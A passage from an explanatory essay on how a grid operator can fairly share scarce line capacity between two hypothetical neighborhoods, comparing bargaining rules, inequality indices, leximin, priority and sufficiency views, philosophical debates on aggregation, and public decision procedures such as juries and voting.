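Hillside and Riverside could each have the full 80 MWh if it had the line to itself. Riverside's 80 MWh would just fit, because 80 × 1.5 is exactly 120. If the fallback is zero, each gets 60% of its best case, which is 48 MWh, the same as an equal split.

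The match is a coincidence of the numbers in the example. Suppose Hillside's demand rises to 120 MWh, all of which the line could carry if Riverside took nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives each neighborhood half of its best case, which is 60 MWh for Hillside and 40 for Riverside. The equal split stays at 48 each, and the allocation under Nash's rule doesn't change either. The total-benefit rule would send Hillside all 120. The operator therefore has to choose whether "equal terms" means the same number of megawatt-hours or the same fraction of each neighborhood's best case.

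The two bargaining rules also respond differently to network improvements. On a different, hypothetical grid, either neighborhood could have 80 MWh alone, or both could have 60. Nash's rule gives them 60 each. An upgrade then allows the operator to send Hillside 80 and Riverside 56. Nash's rule selects this new option because it raises the product of the two amounts from 3,600 to 4,480, so the upgrade leaves Riverside with 4 MWh less. If the operator can also choose mixtures of the available options, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both neighborhoods 61.5 after the upgrade. Matt and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since customers have little incentive to invest if they could get less after an upgrade meant to help them.

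### Four solar schemes from one formula

Matt and colleagues applied the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to solar curtailment, for which engineers had proposed many competing definitions of fairness. They showed that four existing schemes use the same formula with different fallbacks and best cases.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Two houses share a transformer that can pass 4 kW of net export. The first could generate 10 kW and is using 2 kW, and the second could generate 6 kW and is using 4 kW. Since they use 6 kW together and can export another 4 kW, their panels can produce at most 10 kW of a possible 16 kW.

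| What the scheme equalizes | Fallback | Best case | First house generates | Second house generates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible generation | Nothing | All it could generate | 6.25 kW | 3.75 kW |
| Share of possible export | Its own demand | All it could generate | 5.2 kW | 4.8 kW |
| Amount exported | Its own demand | Its own demand plus a fixed export allowance | 4 kW | 6 kW |
| Amount curtailed | Possible generation minus a fixed cut | All it could generate | 7 kW | 3 kW |

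All four schemes produce the same 10 kW, so none of them is more efficient here. Equalizing the share of generation or the amount curtailed forces the second house to buy electricity even though its own panels could have covered its needs. The two schemes with demand as the fallback prevent this by treating the use of one's own solar power as a right. Matt and colleagues also point out that equalizing the amount curtailed may not work in practice, because there is no guarantee that the network can cope when everyone takes the same fixed cut.

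They then simulated one day, in 15-minute steps, for a neighborhood in Walenstadt, Switzerland, with five customers who both use and generate electricity. They scaled artificial demand and solar profiles to the sizes of the real installations, and required the voltage to stay within 5% of its nominal value. Besides the four schemes, they tested Nash's rule applied to exports and a rule that minimized total curtailment.

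At noon, when solar output peaked, minimizing total curtailment treated customers very unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. Nash's rule also led to rather unequal cuts that varied with distance. The four Kalai-Smorodinsky schemes equalized the quantities they were defined to equalize. When Matt and colleagues equalized the share of possible exports, the voltage at one connection point reached its upper limit around midday, so the operator couldn't have raised everyone's share.

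The simulation confirms that the formula works on a realistic network, but it can't establish which scheme the people of Walenstadt would find fair. It also made each 15-minute decision independently, so a customer who lost output at noon got no credit for that loss in later decisions.

Matt and colleagues conclude that the four schemes share the same underlying axioms and differ only in their reference points. That is right, but the reference points mostly determine the division. If an operator declares that Hillside's best case is 90 MWh and Riverside's is 30, with a fallback of zero, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them 80 and 26.7, which is the total-benefit allocation. An operator who can freely choose the reference points can use the formula to justify almost any division that uses the whole line. The formula's advantage is that the operator has to publish those points, and residents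 can dispute them.

### When equality makes everyone worse off

As a shortcut, many engineers minimize a measure of inequality. The Gini index is zero when everyone has the same share and rises as shares diverge, while Jain's index starts at one and falls. *Computation of Price Signals for Controlling Flexible Prosumers in Distribution Grids* (2026) describes an earlier study that used Jain's index to reduce price differences between customers. The paper's own fairness objective minimizes the variance of what customers pay for their grid connection.

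Matt and colleagues show the danger with a two-person example. One allocation gives the two people benefits of 2 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 1. They calculate the two-person Gini index as the difference between the benefits divided by their sum, which is 1/3 for the first allocation and zero for the second. An operator that minimizes the index chooses the second, so the first person loses a unit and nobody gains. Variance and Jain's index lead to the same choice.

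Minimizing inequality alone can leave everyone worse off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares costs of 1 and 2 for two people with costs of 3 each. Both people are better off with the first pair, but the Gini index favors the second. On the line to Hillside and Riverside, delivering 10 MWh to each would score as well as 48 each and better than 60 and 40, even though it leaves most of the line's capacity unused.

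The indices are still useful for describing an outcome. Hall and colleagues also show that an operator can safely include a Gini term in its objective if it adds the term to average cost and keeps its weight small enough that raising anyone's cost always makes the objective worse. Rhodes and Mathieu avoid waste by first making the smallest limit as large as possible, then holding it there and maximizing the total of all limits. This uses any capacity that couldn't have helped the worst-served customer.

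The same problem arises in philosophy. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes John Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, "however large or small the amount may be". On this view, two neighborhoods with equal claims are treated fairly even if neither gets any power. Broome doesn't recommend this, because fairness is only one consideration. But an operator that serves locations on equal terms needs a separate reason to use the line's full capacity, which the Pareto condition provides.

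### Taking turns and drawing lots

During load shedding, the operator may only be able to switch whole feeders on or off, so it can't give everybody a little less power. For indivisible goods, Broome proposes a lottery, which gives people with equal claims an equal chance instead of an equal share. When claims differ in strength, he would weight the chances accordingly, so somebody has to put a number on each claim.

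Blackouts recur, however, so the operator can also have locations take turns. Hall and colleagues compare the options using an example in which a burden falls on two people twice. Each time, either one person takes all of it and bears 10 units, or they split it and bear 8 each. Splitting it both times leaves each person with a total of 16, while alternating leaves each with 10. A separate coin toss each time also gives each an expected total of 10, but half the time the same person loses twice and bears 20. Tossing once to decide who goes first, then alternating, avoids that risk.

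Splitting is best if we judge each occasion separately, because nobody ever bears more than 8 at a time, but alternating is best if we judge what people have actually borne by the end. Repeated coin tosses look as good as alternating only before the results are known. For rolling blackouts, a fresh lottery every evening is hard to defend when a simple rota would prevent a run of bad luck.

A fair rota may need unequal turns. If Hillside is served first, it takes 80 MWh and leaves 26.7 for Riverside. If Riverside is served first, it takes 80 and leaves nothing. Alternating evenings would average 40 MWh for Hillside and 53.3 for Riverside. For both to average 48, Hillside has to go first on three evenings out of five. If the operator can divide the supply, giving each location 48 MWh every evening is better than the rota, which would leave Hillside without any power on two evenings in five.

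Turn-taking also depends on the controller carrying out the later steps of its plans. Many controllers plan several hours ahead, carry out only the first step and then make a new plan. In a simulation by Hall and colleagues, one such plan gave a household no grid energy at first and made up for it later. They point out that if the controller keeps postponing the later steps, the household may never get its turn.

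The remedy is to record how much each location has already benefited and compensate whichever is behind. Hall and colleagues also simulated a bus operator that divides its spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week. In a week when the city was busy every day, planning around average demand left a large gap between the two zones. Tracking and compensating in this way made the gap much smaller.

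### Need and large demand

The most common complaint about equal shares is that they ignore what people need. A street of retirement homes gets the same allocation as a street where most of the load is car chargers. Equal shares for each location can also be unequal per person. If Hillside had twice as many residents as Riverside, giving each location 48 MWh would leave each Hillside resident with half as much as each Riverside resident. Hall and colleagues note that the exponents in Nash's rule can account for this. If Hillside's gain counts twice in the product, Hillside gets 80 MWh and Riverside gets 26.7, the same split the total-benefit rule would choose. Each Hillside resident would then get one and a half times as much as each Riverside resident, because the longer wire still reduces Riverside's share.

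Rules based on shares of demand have the opposite fault: they reward whoever asks for more. When Hillside's demand rose from 80 to 120 MWh, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave it 12 MWh more and took 8 from Riverside. Residents might exaggerate their demand, so Hall and colleagues favor measured quantities, which nobody can misreport. But meter readings don't show whether electricity powers a medical device or a heated driveway, and a neighborhood that used more would still get more. For solar panels, Matt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it encourages people to invest. During a shortage, however, the households with the most appliances would get the most electricity. A fixed entitlement per person removes that reward but again ignores need.

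The operator can build need into the fallback. Suppose medical equipment and refrigeration require 30 MWh in Riverside and 10 in Hillside, and the operator guarantees both amounts. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then gives Riverside about 52 MWh and Hillside about 41, so the neighborhood with the longer wire gets more. But to set those guarantees, the operator has to decide which needs are essential in each place, which means comparing people. If it will make such comparisons, it also has to explain why its concern for the worse-off neighborhood should end at the guarantee.

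## The case for putting the worst-off location first

People who would put the worst-off first think an operator should keep prioritizing them even after any guarantee is met, because they judge an outage by the condition it leaves people in. An hour without power may mean a late dinner in one home and a trip to the hospital in another, where somebody relies on an oxygen concentrator or can't escape the heat. Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, attribute such differences between communities to income, demographics, access to essential services and the ability to cope with an interruption. If more people in Riverside are in danger when the power fails, Riverside is still worse off when megawatt-hours are equal across locations.

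Equal percentage cuts have a similar weakness. *Fair Allocation Based Soft Load Shedding* (2020) points out that many households already use electricity only for basic needs. The same percentage cut may force one family to turn off a second freezer and another to turn off its only refrigerator.

Supporters can also question the figure of 1.5, because it depends on the cable someone chose to install. If the utility spent less on Riverside because its residents were poor or had little influence, an operator that counts the weak line against them puts them at a disadvantage again every evening. How far this argument applies depends on the history of each network, since some feeders are weak simply because they are long.

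Objectives that sound purely technical can add to the disadvantage. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024) note in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* that an operator who sheds load to reduce line losses will tend to cut off remote places. They simulated the failure of the largest generator on a small test network, which left 440 MW of capacity for 518 MW of demand. With no effective limit on inequality, all the cuts fell on three locations, and one of them lost almost its entire supply. A tight limit spread the cuts much more widely and added only about 1 MW to the total. The location that lost the most megawatts was not the one that lost the largest share of its demand, so which location counts as worst off depends on which of the two the operator measures.

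### Leximin, priority and sufficiency

Putting the worst-off first can mean at least three rules. One is maximin, under which the operator makes the lowest level of welfare as high as possible. Maximin is best known from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities in a society's basic institutions should benefit its least advantaged members. He had constitutions and economic systems in mind, so applying the rule to a power line extends his view.

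Maximin ignores everyone above the minimum. Amartya Sen's refinement, leximin, raises the lowest level first, then the second-lowest, and so on. *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi, 2026) gives an example in which three households want 10, 9 and 1 kW, and the supply is 11 kW. The smallest user can never get more than 1 kWh in an hour, so maximin allows the household that wants 10 kW to get only 1 kWh as well, while the one that wants 9 kW gets 8.1 kWh. Leximin gives these two larger users about 4.7 kWh each.

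If megawatt-hours measure welfare, leximin gives Hillside and Riverside 48 each, the same as an equal split. The two rules give different results when equal amounts of electricity leave people at different levels of welfare. Suppose again that essential needs take 30 MWh in Riverside and 10 in Hillside, and that welfare depends on how much each neighborhood has beyond that. Leximin then gives Riverside 56 MWh and Hillside 36, so each has 26 MWh more than its essential needs.

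Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes giving priority to the worse-off from aiming for equality. It discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a choice between a greater benefit for one child and a smaller one for a child who is worse off. Someone who aims for equality cares about the gap between the children. On Parfit's view, now known as prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off.

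Parfit's unpublished manuscript *On giving priority to the worse off* (1991) applies this extra weight to welfare, not resources. The earlier square-root example already assumed that each additional megawatt-hour adds less welfare than the one before. A prioritarian also discounts the welfare itself, because each additional unit matters less the better off somebody already is. If the operator takes the square root of each neighborhood's welfare before adding them up, Hillside gets 64 MWh and Riverside 37, instead of 72 and 32. Stronger discounting moves both amounts toward 48 but never gives Riverside more than Hillside, as long as equal electricity produces equal welfare.

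The third rule, sufficiency, comes from Harry Frankfurt, who argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. An operator can apply it as a service floor, a minimum that every location gets before the operator optimizes anything else. With a floor of 32 MWh, Riverside takes 48 units of the line, and the other 72 units carry 72 MWh to Hillside. This is the same allocation as the original square-root solution, but the operator can reach it without knowing how welfare rises with electricity.

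Somebody has to decide how much is enough, and the operator needs another rule for severe shortages. If a fault reduced the line's capacity from 120 units to 60, floors of 32 MWh in both neighborhoods would take 80 units, so the operator could not meet both. De Carvalho and colleagues describe threshold rules as an attempt to find a middle point between fairness and efficiency. The level of the floor determines where that point lies. A common floor of 48 MWh would use the whole line and turn the rule into maximin.

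### Why a fixed weight flips the whole shortage

The easiest way to add priority to existing software is to multiply Riverside's megawatt-hours by a weight, *w*:

maximize h + w × r

Per unit of line capacity, Hillside now scores 1 and Riverside scores w ÷ 1.5. If w is below 1.5, Hillside gets 80 MWh and Riverside gets 26.7, the same as with no weight. If w is above 1.5, Riverside gets 80 MWh and Hillside gets none, the same jump as when Hillside's willingness to pay fell from $668 to $666. If w is exactly 1.5, every allocation that fills the line scores the same.

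This happens because the objective is linear. The last megawatt-hour counts as much as the first, so whichever neighborhood gets the first unit of capacity gets every unit until its demand is met. With diminishing returns, each megawatt-hour that Riverside receives makes the next one there less valuable, so the operator stops increasing Riverside's share well before Hillside loses all power. The table shows the results of applying the same weights to the amounts and to their square roots.

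| Weight on Riverside | Linear: Hillside and Riverside (MWh) | Square root: Hillside and Riverside (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 and 26.7 | 72 and 32 |
| 1.4 | 80 and 26.7 | 52 and 45 |
| 1.6 | 0 and 80 | 44 and 50 |
| 2 | 0 and 80 | 33 and 58 |

A fixed weight of 1.6 also fits Parfit's idea poorly, because the priority he describes depends on how badly off people are. It should shrink as Riverside becomes better off and pass to Hillside once Hillside is the neighborhood without power.

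Floors keep either neighborhood from losing everything, but a small change in the weight can still cause a large swing in the allocation. If both neighborhoods have a floor of 32 MWh, a weight just below 1.5 gives Hillside 72 MWh and Riverside 32, and a weight just above 1.5 gives Hillside 32 and Riverside 58.7.

### Dividing connection time among households

Some operators can only switch homes on or off, so they have to ration power by time. *Fairly Wired* (2025) works out leximin for this case. In its model, the supply is constant and every household has a known demand. Partial supply is worth nothing to a household, and its welfare is the fraction of the period for which it has power. The total demand of the homes that are on at any moment can't exceed the supply, and each of them must be connected to the power station through homes that are also on.

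Suppose three households need 2 kW each and the supply is 4 kW. The second household gets its power through the first, and the third has a separate line. The operator can keep the first on throughout and power each of the others half the time. Maximin also allows the operator to switch off the first household whenever the third is on, since everyone would still have power half the time. Leximin rules this out because the first household would lose power without anyone else gaining.

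Finding the exact best schedule is hard. Even if every home has its own line to the station, deciding whether all of them can have power at least half the time is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The difficulty comes from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum.

*Fairly Wired* therefore gives an approximate algorithm for networks whose lines branch but never form loops. The algorithm assigns each household a weight and looks for the set of homes with the largest total weight that the supply and the lines allow. It works from the ends of the branches back toward the station, recording the least electricity needed to reach each possible total weight. A general method from earlier work uses these searches to determine how long to power each set they find. The result can come as close to the leximin optimum as the operator wants, and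 the computing time grows manageably with the number of households and the precision.

Each search maximizes a weighted sum, as the linear controller did, but sharing time between the winners avoids the flip. The rota worked the same way, giving both neighborhoods the same average by putting Hillside first on three evenings out of five.

*Fairly Wired* proves these results mathematically and includes no tests on real households. Baghel and colleagues tested a related method, which aims to maximize the connection time of the household that gets the least, on data from 367 households in Nigeria. Their method connects overlapping groups of homes in turn. If three homes need 2, 1 and 1 kW and the supply is 3 kW, alternating between two separate groups gives each home power half the time, but rotating through the three possible pairs gives each home power two-thirds of the time. On the Nigerian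 data, the household with the least connection time got more than it did under earlier methods.

However, homes that get power for equal time can receive unequal amounts of energy. If two homes need 3 and 5 kW and the supply is 5 kW, half an hour each gives them 1.5 and 2.5 kWh. To get the same energy in that hour, the smaller user needs 37.5 minutes and the larger 22.5.

### Hospitals and other critical loads

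Operators already give some users priority. According to Mao and colleagues, utilities repairing a grid after a disaster generally restore the high-voltage backbone first, then areas where they can reconnect a lot of demand quickly. On local networks, they commonly put hospitals, water-treatment plants, telecommunications and emergency services first.

This practice shows that utilities don't treat every megawatt-hour as equally important, but it is weaker evidence for putting the worst-off first. A hospital treats patients from both neighborhoods, so an operator maximizing total welfare would protect it too. And if the operator can only switch whole feeders, houses on the hospital's feeder keep their power however rich their residents are.

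A controller can apply this kind of priority as a strict order instead of a weight. In *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024), every load has a criticality value between 0 and 1, and the controller cuts loads with lower values first. No number of lower-rated loads can outweigh a higher-rated one, but small differences in score become decisive. The controller has to cut every home rated 0.79 before it can cut a clinic rated 0.80.

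### When one location could absorb everything

Suppose Riverside's line is so weak that each megawatt-hour takes 11 units of capacity instead of 1.5. Leximin still gives the neighborhoods equal amounts, but now only 10 MWh each. Raising Riverside from 9 MWh to 10 cuts Hillside from 21 to 10. With more neighborhoods on the line, all would fall toward the level of the one hardest to serve.

A committed supporter of leximin can accept this because Hillside was still better off before the last transfer. Most people would probably stop earlier, and the other two rules allow that. If the operator maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, a fairly strong form of priority, Hillside gets 60 MWh and Riverside gets 5.5. With a floor of 5 MWh, Hillside gets 65 and Riverside gets 5. Both results are harsh on Riverside, but they may leave it enough power for refrigerators and medical equipment.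 Beyond that, a battery or a better cable would help Riverside while taking far less from Hillside, though a dispatch program can't install either.

### Vulnerable households in better-off areas

Mao and colleagues decide who is worst off using the Social Vulnerability Index, which scores a community's capacity to prepare for, respond to and recover from hazards. The index scores whole areas, even though the harm happens to individual households. Suppose Riverside and Hillside each have 1,000 households, with 300 vulnerable households in Riverside and 100 in Hillside. A linear weight of 1.6 would leave Hillside's vulnerable households, a quarter of all the vulnerable households, without power so that Riverside's other 700 households could run all their appliances.

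How serious this is depends on how mixed the neighborhoods are. If meters can limit each home separately, the operator can guarantee every household a minimum and use the area score only to allocate the rest. If they can't, a minimum for each area at least prevents a high score in one place from causing a blackout in another. Mao and colleagues include such a safeguard, guaranteeing each location a set fraction of the service it would get under a plan that ignores vulnerability.

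### Whether many small losses can outweigh a large one

Suppose a megawatt-hour could either keep several home ventilators in Riverside running overnight or give thousands of Hillside households another hour of television. A total-benefit rule adds up the hours of television, so with enough households it would send the power to Hillside. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to add up benefits this way.

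*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, which is close to the operator's problem. A worker named Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him requires interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. Scanlon holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle nobody could reasonably reject, and that people can object only on their own behalf. No single viewer has an objection anywhere near as strong as Jones's.

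Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects adding up different people's losses, even when each person stands to lose the same thing. If he had a drug that could save either one stranger or five, he would flip a coin, because none of the five would lose more than the one would. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes. But he says he isn't arguing for sparing somebody merely because that person's pain is greater, so refusing to add up losses doesn't establish that the worst-off should come first.

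A case from Parfit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, shows how maximin differs from deciding by the strongest individual objection. Everyone will die at 30 unless somebody intervenes. One option gives a single person 40 more years, and the other gives five more years to her and to each of a million others. If only the strongest individual objection counts, she should get the 40 years, which Parfit thinks is clearly wrong. Maximin avoids this result because five more years for everybody raises the shortest life from 30 to 35. Scanlon later said that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the "least satisfactory", as Zhang (2024) reports in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*.

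*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) proposes a compromise in which we add up only the claims that are serious enough compared with the strongest one. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) offers a test for which claims are serious enough. People may use their own resources to save themselves from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but not to avoid a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, while no number of headaches can. By the same reasoning, lost television would never count against the ventilators, but a loss of heating in thousands of homes on a freezing night might.

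Voorhoeve also reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave both of the answers his rule implies. Another 31% thought that no number of headaches or paraplegias could outweigh a death, as maximin implies. Only 4% thought that enough of either could, as utilitarianism and standard prioritarian weighting both imply. Voorhoeve says the sample was far from representative, but the last result matters for the operator because extra weight for Riverside only raises the number of television hours needed to outweigh the ventilators, and a large enough city can still supply that many.

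Voorhoeve's rule is harder to put into software. Critics say it makes the choice between two options depend on which others are available, though he contests this objection. Such dependence would violate the independence condition, and there may then be no single formula for a controller to maximize.

Small losses to many people can also hide a large loss to one of them. Steuwer describes a government that must either cause one man to lose a leg or expose forty million Californians to a dust that will kill exactly one of them, a person with a genetic predisposition whom nobody can identify. Steuwer argues that this person has a full-strength objection because their fate is already settled, even though each identifiable resident faces a risk of only one in forty million. If a random process picked the victim after the exposure, Steuwer would count only the tiny risk to each person. A short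 blackout across Hillside resembles the dust if someone in the neighborhood depends on a ventilator with a dead backup battery, and an operator that counts only lost television hours will overlook the danger to that person.

The usual defense of favoring the larger group is that everyone benefits from the policy in the long run. Taurek accepts a version of this for a publicly owned rescue ship on a volcanic island. If people don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts, they can all agree in advance to rescue the larger group, since that gives each of them the best chance of rescue. But if most people live in the north and a few live permanently in the south, the southerners would pay the same as everyone else for a worse chance. Taurek thinks they might demand a more equal policy, lower contributions or compensation. Riverside's residents have the same reason to bargain, because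 they will be at the end of the line every evening.

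## The case for letting a public body set the rule

The fourth position holds that the main problem is authority: the engineer who configures the dispatch software has none to bargain with a Riverside resident who wants a better deal. Reasonable people reject each of the other three rules, so a designer who picks one governs people who never agreed to it and can't vote the designer out.

On this view, a regulator or an elected body should choose the rule before a shortage, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and the operator should carry the rule out. Such a body has a mandate, meaning authority the public has given it through elections or the law. A mandate makes a decision legitimate, so people who dislike it still have a reason to accept it, but it doesn't make the decision right. A council could adopt any of the three rules, and its members would still need the arguments for and against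 each one to decide how to vote.

There is good evidence that people disagree about how much distribution matters. Joon, Celis and colleagues (2026), in *Climate justice orientation is linked to preferences for decarbonisation policy design*, asked 2,230 Swiss voters about four principles: reducing inequality, limiting excess, making sure everyone has enough, and minimizing total cost. About 39% strongly supported the first three, 51% moderately supported all four, and only 10% cared little about distribution. The questions concerned climate policy, so the percentages could differ for power cuts. Still, a designer who maximizes total welfare and ignores distribution is adopting the view of that 10%, and the largest group's moderate support for all four principles doesn't settle how to trade one against another.

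### Complaints about the full Dutch grid

The Netherlands ran short of grid capacity before anyone had agreed how to share it. More than half the country is affected, and over 10,000 parties are waiting for new connections, some for seven to ten years. For *Adapting to limited grid capacity* (2025), de Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues interviewed 16 people in 2023 who were affected by the congestion or working to relieve it. They came from grid operators, energy developers, research institutes, an energy community, the national government and similar organizations. All had at least three years' experience in the electricity sector, so the interviews show what insiders consider unfair, and households may see it differently.

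The interviews produced 13 complaints, which de Winkel and colleagues sorted by whether they concerned the outcome, the procedure or both.

| What the complaint concerned | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | Connecting applicants in order of arrival; a focus on markets and profits that favors large users |
| Both | Favoring existing customers over those waiting; putting reliability ahead of cost without asking the public; unexplained requests to cut use or output; unexplained choices of pilot projects; unexplained differences between grid operators |
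| Procedure only | Doubts about how severe the congestion is; unpredictable policy; pressure to electrify despite a full grid; dependence on private IT companies; disregard for customers' limited flexibility; disregard for what customers know |

The complaint about unexplained requests is closest to the Hillside and Riverside problem. An employee of a grid operator asked when to call on a solar park and when to call on a wind park at the same substation. Interviewees suggested taking turns, comparing carbon footprints or trusting whichever forecast is more reliable. They didn't agree on the criteria but stressed that the decisions should be transparent and consistent, roughly as the fourth position predicts.

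Transparency wouldn't have fully satisfied the interviewees, though. All 16 thought it unjust to connect applicants in order of arrival when capacity is scarce, even though that rule is clear. De Winkel and colleagues also warn against concluding that procedure matters more than outcome, since interviewees complained about the focus on markets and profits more often than about many of the procedural problems.

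### Surveys on outages, curtailment and regional prices

If most people favored the same rule, a designer could adopt it. The closest thing to a test for outages is Murray-Tuite's *Public Perception of Power Restoration Priorities* (2024), which analyzes a US survey in which about 1,700 people ranked six hypothetical rules for restoring power and transport after a disaster. Essential services came first for 43%, and 48% put "those who pay the most" last, compared with the 17% that random ranking would produce. Respondents clearly rejected willingness to pay as a restoration rule, but their rankings don't help much in choosing between Hillside and Riverside once the hospital has power.

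EDRC's *The UK zonal pricing debate and what it means for energy equity* (2025) cites a poll in which 58.9% of over 3,000 people in England and Wales thought it unfair to divide Britain into electricity price zones. RenewableUK, a trade association that opposed the zones, commissioned that poll. Energymagz reports another in which 85% of more than 2,000 consumers called the plan "not very fair". In Scotland, where prices would have fallen the most, the journalist Greenberg describes a poll of 1,020 people in which 41% opposed zones and 25% supported them.

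Octopus Energy, which wanted zonal pricing, also commissioned a survey. Envirotec's *Scottish businesses crippled by soaring energy costs and back zonal pricing* (2025) reports a sample of 234 Scottish businesses, and National Sustainability News' *Zonal pricing a Scottish fix* reports 64% support and 14% opposition. Each sponsor got the answer it wanted, which is a reason not to treat a commissioned poll as a mandate, although businesses and the general public may really disagree.

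People's judgments also depend on what they know. In *Curtailment and Network Voltage Analysis Study (CANVAS)*, Australian participants generally accepted that cuts to solar output would fall unevenly. They tended to assume that dense new housing developments would lose the most, but remote rural homes at the end of a feeder may lose more. People who accept uneven cuts because they are mistaken about who loses could change their minds once the utility publishes the figures.

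Even the wording of a question can affect whether people call a division fair. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) had online participants play pirates dividing treasure. Participants rated their own share as fairer when they could see everybody's share, when they didn't know how much the others valued each item, and when they were asked whether the share was acceptable instead of whether they wanted to swap. A treasure game is very different from a blackout, but a regulator that asks Riverside "Is 40 MWh acceptable?" may get a more favorable answer than one that asks "Would you rather have Hillside's supply?"

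### Hearings, juries and algorithms built with the public

Regulators traditionally turn such opinions into a rule through a hearing. They publish a proposal, take comments and testimony, and issue a decision with reasons, which the losing side can usually challenge in court. Companies with lawyers can take part in hearings more easily than tenants who work in the evening.

A citizens' jury is meant to correct this. A small cross-section of residents, often chosen by lottery, hears experts and makes recommendations. The Netherlands has tried something similar, a citizens' council on energy. RVO's *Rapport onderzoek inwonerraad energie* (2024) concludes that the process is good and desirable but that the government shouldn't leave the energy transition to citizens alone. A jury's mandate also depends on people who didn't take part. In the University of Groningen's follow-up survey, *De mening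 over het proces van de inwonerraad energie en zijn adviezen*, non-members considered the council slightly less useful than its members did, but just as acceptable.

Larger groups can express priorities by dividing points. In Utrecht, 617 residents each divided 100 points among four approaches to taking 22,000 homes off natural gas, according to TU Delft's *Participatieve Waarde Evaluatie (PWE) voor het kiezen van aardgasvrije wijken*. Most preferred a mix, and keeping housing costs from rising got the most points, 35 on average. That average could mean that everybody gave it about 35 points or that a third of residents gave it nearly all of theirs, and a council would probably want to treat those two cases differently.

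WeBuildAI (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes an early case of participatory algorithm design, developed with a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food on to local organizations. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of their own priorities, for instance by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, the models ranked the recipients and the software combined the rankings. Because people don't have to vote on each decision, the method could in principle keep pace with a power grid. Participants also had to decide how much weight each group's models should have.

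Some forms of participation don't produce a mandate. For *Het publieksverhaal van Het Grote Stroomgesprek* (2026), van de Mast, Nellestein and van der Valk held sessions with 92 and then 37 members of the Dutch public on behalf of the energy ministry and the grid operators. The sessions produced a shared story about why the grid is full and how households can help, but no rule for sharing capacity. *LLM-Based Community Surveys for Operational Decision Making in Interconnected Utility Infrastructures* (2025) proposes simulating community surveys with language models to guide repairs after a disaster. It acknowledges that the fairness in its results reflects the values embedded in the prompts. Whoever writes the prompts therefore chooses those values without a mandate, as the designer would, because simulated residents can't confer one.

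### Voting by head or by district

Whoever chooses the voting method can in effect choose the allocation. Suppose the line serves Hillside, which now has 60,000 residents, and four small districts farther out with 10,000 each, and everyone votes for the rule that gives their own district the most electricity. If each resident has one vote, the total-benefit rule stays in place by 60,000 to 40,000. If each district has one vote, Hillside loses four to one, and a resident of a small district has six times the voting weight of a Hillside resident.

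In 1946, Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise that gives each district a voting weight proportional to the square root of its population. One voter is less likely to tip the result in a large district, but the chance falls only with the square root of the district's size, so these weights give every voter about the same influence. Hillside would have a weight of 245 and each small district 100, so the four small districts together would still outvote it. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but residents on the same stretch of wire tend to want the same thing.

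Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution. That requirement protects both sides, but on this line it would stop either side from passing a new rule, so the software would keep doing whatever it already did.

Sweden has four electricity price zones, and the government would prefer one, according to Holmberg's *Zonal pricing in Sweden* (2025). Bodecker Partners' *I gränslandet mellan el och ekonomi* estimates that a single zone would cost industry in the two northern zones 500 million to 1 billion kronor a year, more than industry in the two southern zones would save. Most Swedes live in the south, so a vote with one vote per person could approve the merger even though industry as a whole would lose money. If each zone had one vote instead, the two northern zones could block it.

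Majorities can also contradict themselves when there are three or more options. Suppose the voters fall into three equal groups with these rankings:

- total benefit, then equal terms, then priority for the worst-off
- equal terms, then priority for the worst-off, then total benefit
- priority for the worst-off, then total benefit, then equal terms

Two-thirds of the members prefer total benefit to equal terms, two-thirds prefer equal terms to priority for the worst-off, and two-thirds prefer priority for the worst-off to total benefit. The winner depends on which pair the chair puts to the vote first. Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. Rankings contain no comparisons of welfare, so a body that combines them faces the same obstacle as an operator that can't compare Hillside's benefits with Riverside's.

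So the public body has to solve the same aggregation problem as the designer, with votes instead of megawatt-hours. Its defenders can accept this and point out that residents already use some voting method to decide on taxes and schools and know how to change it, which isn't true of a weight in a configuration file. This is a strong reply, but it offers little to a district that loses every vote. Riverside would also need a service floor that a simple majority can't remove.

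### People without a vote

Some of the people affected by a rule cannot vote for the body that sets it. A city council that sets priorities for its traffic signals answers to residents, but many of the drivers waiting on the side streets live elsewhere. Some American water districts allow only landowners to vote, which excludes renters. Mouter argues in *Participatory Value Evaluation* that democracy means involving citizens in government decisions that significantly affect them. By that standard, a daily commuter has a better claim to a say in signal priorities than a resident who never drives.

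Future residents are harder to include. One of the Dutch interviewees complained that the grid is very reliable, but "only for the happy few that already have a grid connection". Several interviewees thought lower reliability standards would make room for newcomers. Connected households have little reason to vote for more power cuts so that others can move in. A jury can reserve seats for commuters and tenants, but future residents need someone else to speak for them and can't dismiss a representative who does it badly.

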